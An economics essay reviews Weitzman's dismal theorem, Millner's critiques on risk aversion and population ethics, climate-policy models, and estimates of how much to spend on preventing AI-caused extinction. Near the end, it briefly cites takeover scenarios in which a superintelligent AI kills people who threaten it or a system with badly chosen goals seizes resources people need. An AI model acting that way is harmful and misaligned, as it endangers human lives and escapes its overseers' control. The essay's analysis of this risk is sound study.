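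### Adding up different attitudes to risk

In Millner's example, a person's utility is U(c) = −(v + c)^(−φ). Today's consumption is 1, v is a positive constant that is the same for everyone, and φ is higher for people who are more averse to risk. Everyone's utility at zero consumption is finite, at −v^(−φ). If v is 0.1, someone with φ = 1 has relative risk aversion of 1.8 at today's consumption and utility of −10 at zero consumption. For someone with φ = 10, these figures are 10 and −10 billion.

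Millner lets φ follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, so the share of people with a very high φ falls roughly as e^(−φ/θ). Averaging everyone's utility gives a social utility of

−[1 + θ ln(v + c)]^(−k)

The bracket reaches zero, and social utility reaches minus infinity, at

c* = e^(−1/θ) − v

With v = 0.1 and θ = 1, c* is 27 percent of current consumption. Any chance of consumption falling below that level makes expected social welfare minus infinity, although each person's utility is finite. This holds even if neither φ nor consumption has a fat-tailed distribution. At zero consumption, raising φ by 1 multiplies a person's disutility by 10 but makes such people only about 2.7 times rarer, so their combined contribution keeps growing as φ rises.

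A real population has a most risk-averse member, so average utility would be finite, but that person could account for most of it. Among 8 billion people, with k and θ both equal to 1, the highest φ would be about 23. That one person would lower average utility at zero consumption by about 12 trillion, while the median person's utility there is about −5.

The calculation depends on how much each person's utility counts. Millner relies on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society all follow the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights. Multiplying someone's utility function by a positive number changes their influence on the sum without changing any of their choices. Millner gives everyone equal weight and notes that Harsanyi's axioms do not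 require comparable utilities. However, equal weights have no definite meaning unless utilities are measured in a common unit.

Dividing each person's utility by v^(−φ) leaves their choices unchanged, but everyone's utility then runs from −1 at zero consumption towards 0 as consumption grows. The social average can no longer fall below −1, so the divergence disappears.

This scale, however, almost ignores the everyday interests of risk-averse people. With v = 0.1, an extra unit of consumption today for someone with φ = 10 counts about four billionths as much as a unit for someone with φ = 1. We could instead give everyone the same marginal utility today, which is roughly what cost-benefit analysis does when it adds up people's willingness to pay. The divergence then returns, at 30 percent of current consumption instead of 27. Millner's result therefore holds under at least one familiar way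 of comparing people, but it does not follow from attitudes to risk alone.

Millner adds that social welfare would also diverge under a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person. That person would be the most risk-averse, and with v = 0.1 any chance of losing more than a tenth of consumption would be infinitely bad. This result also depends on how utilities are scaled. Everyone consumes the same amount, so when utilities run from −1 to 0, the worst-off people are those least averse to risk.

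### Nordhaus's asteroid argument

Millner uses Nordhaus's asteroid example to resist an inference from how little governments spend on asteroid defence. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With CRRA utility and η above 1, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000), a conclusion he finds unrealistic. He developed the argument in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). According to a summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, he put the annual chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at one in 100 million, and noted that the US government spent only $4 million a year tracking the threat.

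Millner uses this evidence against CRRA utility for individuals but denies that it reveals society's willingness to pay, because only a few people decide on asteroid budgets and they are unlikely to include the most risk-averse members of the population. In the example above, with k and θ equal to 1, a randomly chosen legislature of 500 would have about a 2 percent chance of including anyone with φ above 10. But leaving those people out matters only if the weights allow them to dominate social welfare, which is the assumption in dispute.

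A simpler problem with Nordhaus's inference is that $4 million is not obviously a small amount for so small a risk. If λ, Weitzman's value-of-life parameter, is 100, a one in 100 million annual risk justifies spending about a millionth of annual consumption. For the United States in 2011, that was roughly $10 million a year, or $100 million if λ is 1,000. Spending $4 million is hard to reconcile with an infinite loss but fairly consistent with a very large finite one.

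There may also be little risk left to remove. Open Philanthropy's *asteroid detection* cites NASA as reporting that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. It cites a 2010 estimate by the US National Research Council that the remaining risk from asteroids of all sizes is equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year.

### Three rules for a changing population

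The analysis so far assumes a fixed population, even in futures where consumption falls to zero. Millner calls this "manifestly absurd", since such a collapse would kill most or all of the population. He argues that Weitzman's welfare formula, U(1) + βE[U(c)], can allow for changes in population only if U(c) is the average utility of the people alive. On this reading, Weitzman and the critics who use his formula are implicitly average utilitarians.

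Millner compares this rule with two others. In the table, N is the number of people and A is their average utility. The critical level is the lifetime utility at which adding one more person leaves social welfare unchanged.

| Rule | Social welfare | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | A | A |
| Total utilitarianism | N × A | 0 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | N × (A − α) | α, a positive constant |

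Under average utilitarianism, people whom a decision does not affect can determine which option is better. Suppose one policy leads to one person with utility 5, and another leads to two people with utilities 4 and 7. A bystander has the same utility under both policies. If that utility is 0, the second policy gives the higher average, but if it is 10, the first does. Average utilitarianism can also favour creating a life that is not worth living, because adding someone with utility −5 to a population averaging −10 raises the average.

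Total utilitarianism avoids both problems but implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, a population whose lives are barely worth living is better if it is large enough. For example, a million people at utility 100 rank below 101 million people at utility 1.

Millner prefers the critical-level rule, which the philosopher John Broome also advocates. Under this rule, bystanders have no effect on the ranking, miserable lives always count against an outcome, and adding lives with utility below α cannot compensate for a fall in the average. However, some lives worth living also count against an outcome. If α is 10, a hundred people at utility 5 score −500, while one person at utility −5 scores −15. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) note in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this kind of implication is arguably worse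 than the repugnant conclusion.

Millner finds it acceptable that the critical-level rule can rank some unhappy populations above some happy ones. He argues that if every happy population had to rank above every unhappy one, there could be no case for keeping a small human population alive in unpleasant conditions for the sake of the species. But the critical-level rule does not support keeping such a population alive either. People with negative utility always lower its total, so it ranks their survival below extinction. Valuing the species for its own sake would require another term in the formula.

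His description of Weitzman is also open to question. The formula could assume a fixed population, and then average and total utilitarianism rank policies identically. Weitzman's version with a death level gives the dead a utility of zero, which looks more like total utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas point out that average utilitarianism does not evaluate a world with no people. It therefore provides no measure of how bad extinction would be if the average covers only the people alive at the time.

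The average rule behaves differently if it also covers past people, animals or anyone else the decision cannot affect. Let this background population have size B and average utility b. Adding N people with average utility A changes the overall average by N(A − b)/(B + N), or about N(A − b)/B when B is large. Apart from the constant 1/B, this is the critical-level rule with α = b. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this convergence holds generally, and argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human one. The choice between these two rules may therefore matter less than Millner suggests.

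### The dismal theorem under the critical-level rule

To apply his preferred rule, Millner treats future consumption and future population as jointly uncertain. For each level of consumption c, he replaces the uncertain population with its average, N(c), measured relative to today's. Welfare becomes

W = U(1) − α + β∫N(c)[U(c) − α]p(c)dc

where p(c) is the probability density of future consumption. Each outcome now counts in proportion to its probability and to the number of people left to experience it. Since people cannot live without consumption, N(c) must approach zero as c does, and the worst outcomes lose much of their weight.

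Suppose utility behaves like −c^(1−η) near zero, with η above 1, and population falls like c^m. Their product behaves like −c^(m+1−η), which stays bounded if m is above η − 1, Millner's sufficient condition for finite welfare. With η = 2, population has to fall proportionally faster than consumption. If m is 1.5, cutting consumption to 1 percent of today's level leaves 0.1 percent of the population, each with utility −100, for a total of −0.1. If m is 0.5, a tenth of the population survives and the total is −10, which worsens without limit as consumption falls further. Millner thinks an exponential fall in population very likely, which would satisfy the condition for every η. But as with a fixed population, only bounded utility rules out the divergence for every risk.

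With CRRA utility and η = 2, today's population has a total utility of −1. When m is 1.5, the collapse scores −0.1 and extinction scores 0, so both appear better than the present. Subtracting a positive α for each living person favours extinction even more. This happens because CRRA utility is negative at every level of consumption when η is above 1, while an empty world contributes zero in the second period.

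The remedy is to add a constant to the utility function. If the same people exist under every policy, the constant doesn't change how policies rank, so climate economists can usually ignore it. When population varies, the constant determines which lives count as worth living. Millner defines zero utility as the level at which a life is just worth living, but he does not work out the constant this implies. Adding one changes how bad extinction is, but it does not affect his condition for finite welfare, because −c^(1−η) still dominates as consumption approaches zero.

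With η = 2, utility can be written as 1/z − 1/c, where z is the level of consumption at which life becomes worth living. The table gives the largest share of its consumption that the present generation would pay to remove a 0.5 percent chance of extinction. The calculations assume that α is zero, that there is no discounting, and that every future generation would otherwise be as large and as rich as the present one.

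| Consumption at which life becomes worth living | One future generation | Ten | One hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of today's | 0.5% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 10% of today's | 4.3% | 31% | 82% |
| 1% of today's | 33% | 83% | 98% |

The first column corresponds to Millner's two-period model, which leaves out everyone who would have lived later. His conclusion that the critical-level rule dampens catastrophes is correct about the suffering of survivors, since fewer survivors means less total suffering. But extinction also prevents all later lives, and if those lives would have been above the critical level, a longer future makes the loss larger.

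A positive α reduces the loss from extinction and can turn it into a gain. In the table's first row, each person has a utility of 1 at today's consumption, so any α above 1 would make extinction an improvement. Partial collapse can rank below extinction. If z is 0.1 and α is 2, a disaster that leaves half the population with 5 percent of today's consumption scores −6, compared with zero for an empty world.

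### Climate policy under different population rules

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues have since put these choices into a climate model. Their 2020 paper, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, compares policies that change the probability of human extinction. Their 2017 working paper, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, describes the model in detail and cites Millner on the neglect of population.

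They measure welfare as the expected value of N^κ × A, where N is now the number of people who ever live and A is their average utility above a threshold level of consumption. The exponent κ ranges from 0, which gives average utilitarianism, to 1, which gives the total or critical-level rule depending on what the threshold represents. The threshold provides the constant missing from plain CRRA utility. They give future people less weight only because those people might never exist.

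The model sets the annual risk of extinction at 0.1 percent and adds an amount h for each degree of warming above 1°C. If warming stays at 2°C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving that century is about 90 percent with a negligible h, 82 percent with h = 0.001 and 33 percent with h = 0.01. Méjean and colleagues compared business as usual with policies that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. With ordinary climate damages included, the preferred policies were:

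| Added risk per degree, h | κ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 2°C | 3°C | Business as usual | Business as usual |
| One in a million | 0 | 2°C | 3°C | Business as usual | Business as usual |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2°C | 3°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| One in a million | 1 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |

A small departure from average utilitarianism can change the preferred option from no climate policy to the strictest one. The population rule no longer affects the choice when h is at least one in 10,000, because the 2°C policy is then preferred for every κ and η tested.

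These results fit the table of payments above, where the value of preventing extinction depends mainly on how many later lives count. They do not test Millner's claim about survivors, because the model allows only total extinction, not a gradual decline in population as consumption falls. The experiments also hold fixed the threshold at which a life is worth living, so they do not show how much the results depend on it.

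In a later draft, *When opposites attract* (2019), the same economists searched for the best of 250 carbon budgets, ranging from 400 to 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, instead of comparing three policies. With η = 3 and h at only one in ten million, raising κ from 0 to 1 reduced the best budget from 5,000 billion tonnes to less than 1,600 billion. For values of h between 0.001 and 0.01, the smallest budget was best under every combination of η and κ. At h = 0.1 the best budget was larger again, because later generations were unlikely to exist whatever the present one did.

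A later version, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), describes the catastrophe as a possible sharp decline in population and consumption per person. It finds that strict policies are best when η is low, because ordinary damages to richer future generations then get more weight, and also when η is high, because the catastrophe does.

The effect of raising η depends on what is held fixed. With Weitzman's λ fixed, raising η reduces what society would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Here the threshold is fixed instead, so a higher η makes the catastrophe worse relative to a small loss today. If the threshold is 10 percent of today's consumption and there is one future generation, society would pay 4 percent of consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of extinction when η is 2, and 18 percent when η is 3.

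## What the argument means for spending on AI catastrophe prevention

Besides climate change, Weitzman's 2009 paper lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, "runaway computer systems" and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), and he accepts that each may deserve its own application of the theorem. He still judged climate change the most worrying, while admitting that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He compared it in detail with asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions astronomers know fairly well, and with genetically modified crops, which natural selection would probably keep in check. Climate change worried him more because past experience gives so little basis for limiting estimates of how bad it could get.

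By that standard, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate a frequency. Applications of the theorem to AI are very rare, and Millner's paper does not discuss AI. Economists who recommend large spending on AI safety mostly rely on another argument, which Millner's criticisms affect differently.

### Unlimited losses and finite ones

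The argument for AI safety spending that is closest to Weitzman's combines a tiny probability with an unlimited loss. For extinction, it doesn't need a fat tail, because any chance of zero consumption makes expected CRRA utility minus infinity when η is 1 or more. Any realistic policy leaves some risk of extinction, so expected utility is minus infinity whether a treaty cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent or nothing is done. The calculation therefore gives no more reason to spend on safety than to spend nothing.

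Bounding utility restores the ranking, but it also makes very small probabilities matter much less. By Weitzman's formula for η = 2, a society with λ = 1,000 would give up only a millionth of its consumption to remove a one in a billion risk. Anyone who argues for spending much more has to defend a much larger λ. Millner's point about differing attitudes to risk could bring the infinity back, but only under some ways of weighting people. His point about population also matters. Nobody suffers in an empty world, so the loss has to come from the deaths of people now alive or from the absence of later ones.

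The other argument multiplies a probability of one percent or more by an ordinary, finite value of life. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, distinguished the two arguments in *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture he gave that May. He observed that the value-of-life argument supports a similar conclusion to the dismal theorem without relying on it.

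### Jones's calculation

The main example is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. The $100,000 reflects the value of all the years a person has left, so Jones spreads it over the 10 or 20 years before the risk might materialise and gets 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That would be the right amount only if the spending eliminated the whole risk.

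To allow for spending that works imperfectly, he derives a condition for the best share of income to spend, s:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of annual consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the US average. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. Weitzman's formula for η = 2 rearranges to w/(1 − w) = qλ, which has the same form but no effectiveness term. But Weitzman's w is the most society would pay to remove the risk completely, while Jones's s is the best amount to spend when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

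Jones's utility function is CRRA plus a constant, with risk aversion of 2. Weitzman used the same form and noted that it was essentially identical to one that Robert Hall and Jones had used in 2007 to study health spending. In Weitzman's version, the constant determines the death level, D. Jones sets the value of a life directly, so he doesn't need to choose the constant. In his model, death has a utility of zero and nobody's consumption gets close to zero, so the part of CRRA utility that falls to minus infinity plays no role.

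Jones's full model assumes a single extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones then drew the uncertain parameters at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws and zero in 33 percent, mostly draws where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He concludes from this that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

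### A problem with the units

These results look too high given the model's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The first dollars spent return more than the average, but still only about 42 cents each after allowing for ageing and discounting, so on these numbers society should spend nothing.

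The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of that spending as a cost. The short formula has a similar problem. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent and by $10 million gives $1,000 per person. This is 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, but it has to cover the whole decade.

Jones's equations closely reproduce his published figures, so they can be used to show what changes when the cost covers all ten years. The last column adds his variation with modest concern for the future, which also counts one future generation as large as today's.

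| Extinction risk without spending | Jones's model | Cost counted for ten years | The same, with one future generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

If future generations don't count, the correction makes spending worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. In a rough recalculation, spending is positive in about 15 percent of the random draws instead of 67 percent. The share rises to about half if the risk can be as high as 10 percent, a range Jones also tries. The argument therefore still supports very large spending, but only if the risk is nearer 5 percent than 1 percent, spending is more effective than Jones assumes, or people not yet born count to some extent.

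### How large the risk might be

Many AI researchers do give figures that high. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

Individual estimates vary far more. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collected some of them, without giving dates for when each person made the estimate:

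| Source | Probability of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 0.38% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% |
| Dan Hendrycks | above 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% |

In March 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 5 percent chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody would survive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction.

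None of these figures is a measured frequency. But the disagreement over them is about the probability of one fairly well-defined outcome, whereas the disagreement over climate tails is about how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. A government that accepts the survey's median doesn't need tail statistics to justify spending, but the value-of-life argument gives almost no support to one that accepts LeCun's figure.

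### A planner who would pay a tenth of consumption

Growiec and Prettner reach a stronger conclusion than Jones. They imagine a benevolent planner at the moment when AI takes over economic and political decisions, and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee a good outcome. With a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with AI raising growth to 30 percent a year, the share is 25 percent.

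They use logarithmic utility, which is CRRA with η = 1, and regard this as conservative because most estimates of η are higher. With η above 1, the planner would give up almost everything or refuse to develop the technology. At η = 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent in exchange for 30 percent growth.

Much of this depends on a constant in the utility function, which also determined how bad extinction was under Millner's population rules. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level at which utility is zero, and they also assign death a utility of zero. Their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which would make life just worth living at a little over a dollar a year. When η is 1.5, utility has an upper limit, and people at 47,000 times the zero level have already reached 99.5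 percent of it. Even limitless growth could add only half a percent to their welfare, so the planner will accept very little risk for it.

The table applies their formulas to other zero levels. The middle column uses 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. The last column uses 5 percent for both, which gives the lowest payment in their results for these risks.

| Consumption at which utility is zero | Largest acceptable extinction risk, η = 1.5 | Yearly payment, η = 1, fast growth | Yearly payment, η = 1, slow growth |
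|---|---|---|---|
| 1/47,000 of today's | 0.28% | 25% | 12% |
| 1% of today's | 6% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% of today's | 20% | 17% | 4% |

The payments change relatively little, but the acceptable risk changes by a factor of about 70. The claim that a careful planner would accept almost no extinction risk therefore depends largely on how poor one assumes a person must be before life stops being worth living.

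Growiec and Prettner also seem to be mistaken in saying that their 10 percent figure applies even on LeCun's estimate. In their scenario for LeCun, AI has only a 0.5 percent chance of arriving and taking over, and the two 1 percent risks come after that. Somebody deciding today, before any takeover, would have to multiply those risks by 0.5 percent, which cuts the payment from 25 percent to about 0.14 percent.

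At the other extreme, low risk aversion can make the value of a good outcome infinite. This happens if η is 0.7, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 10 percent or more. The planner would then develop AI at any risk of extinction short of certainty. This result reverses the dismal theorem, with an infinite benefit in place of an infinite loss, and is no better a guide to policy.

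### Whether spending would lower the risk

Millner objected to Weitzman's guaranteed transfer because real policies only change probabilities. Jones's model avoids this problem, since spending lowers the risk but never eliminates it. Growiec and Prettner's planner, by contrast, buys complete safety. But nobody has good evidence for the effectiveness term in Jones's formula, and his assumption about what a whole year's GDP could achieve is little help in estimating what the next billion dollars would do.

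A small budget can be justified by a tiny reduction in risk. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the total is $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and spending more than that is much easier to justify than spending 1 percent of GDP. However, this reasoning shares a difficulty with the unlimited-loss argument, because no one could ever confirm an effect of one in 3.4 million.

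The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the debate over Jones's paper at a conference, doubts that money is the main issue. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that society won't do this because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the cost of safety is mostly lost growth, which Jones's spending model leaves out because it takes income as given. Jones had examined the trade-off between growth and risk separately in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces ordinary mortality.

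Gans also questions the risk itself. He takes the central fear to be that a superintelligent AI would kill people because they threatened its existence. He argues that people would have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them, so it would have no reason to attack. This argument doesn't cover the scenarios Growiec and Prettner describe, in which a system with badly chosen goals takes the energy and materials people need to live, whether or not anyone threatens it. Gans thinks misuse by malicious people is the more pressing danger, and the value-of-life argument would apply equally to that danger.

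He also reports a calculation by Judy Chevalier, who inferred from spending on asteroid defence that society values a life at about $750,000. That value would cut Jones's $100,000 per person to $7,500. The inference has the same weaknesses as Nordhaus's asteroid argument.

Low spending may also reflect poor incentives more than a low value placed on survival. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh points out that developers keep much of the profit from more capable systems, while the benefits of safety spread to rivals, other countries and later generations. Each government can also hope that another will pay. On that account, we would expect small safety budgets even if everyone valued survival highly.

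### From one death to everyone's

Regulators' figure of $10 million per life comes from choices about small risks to individuals and, as Weitzman warned, may be far too low for the end of civilisation. Growiec and Prettner give a reason from evolutionary theory. When one person dies, children and relatives can carry on, but nobody can after extinction, so people may reasonably accept more risk to themselves than to humanity. Growiec and Prettner also worry that the decision to deploy AI will fall to a few political leaders and company heads with an unusually high tolerance for risk. That would be the opposite of Millner's example, in which the most cautious people dominate social welfare.

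The rule for counting future people determines how much larger the value should be. Leigh contrasts the total view with person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the relevant column of the Jones table is the one without future generations. On the total view, counting even one future generation makes spending worthwhile at a 1 percent risk.

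Recognising the danger could also make people less willing to act. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that a constant yearly risk of extinction works like a discount rate. Having children can offset the effect of individual mortality on how much people value the future, but not the effect of extinction. A society that comes to believe the risk is higher therefore cares less about the distant future and invests less in protecting it. They make an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk.

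Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year and people discount future welfare only because of that risk. The expected future is then worth 1,000 years at today's level of welfare, and cutting the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points adds another 1,000 years. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year, the future is worth 100 years and the same cut adds only about five years.

The paradox depends on the danger being permanent. Jones assumes a single period of risk, after which humanity is safe from AI. A higher risk during that period does not reduce the value of the years after it, and there is more risk for spending to remove, so the best budget in his model rises with the risk.
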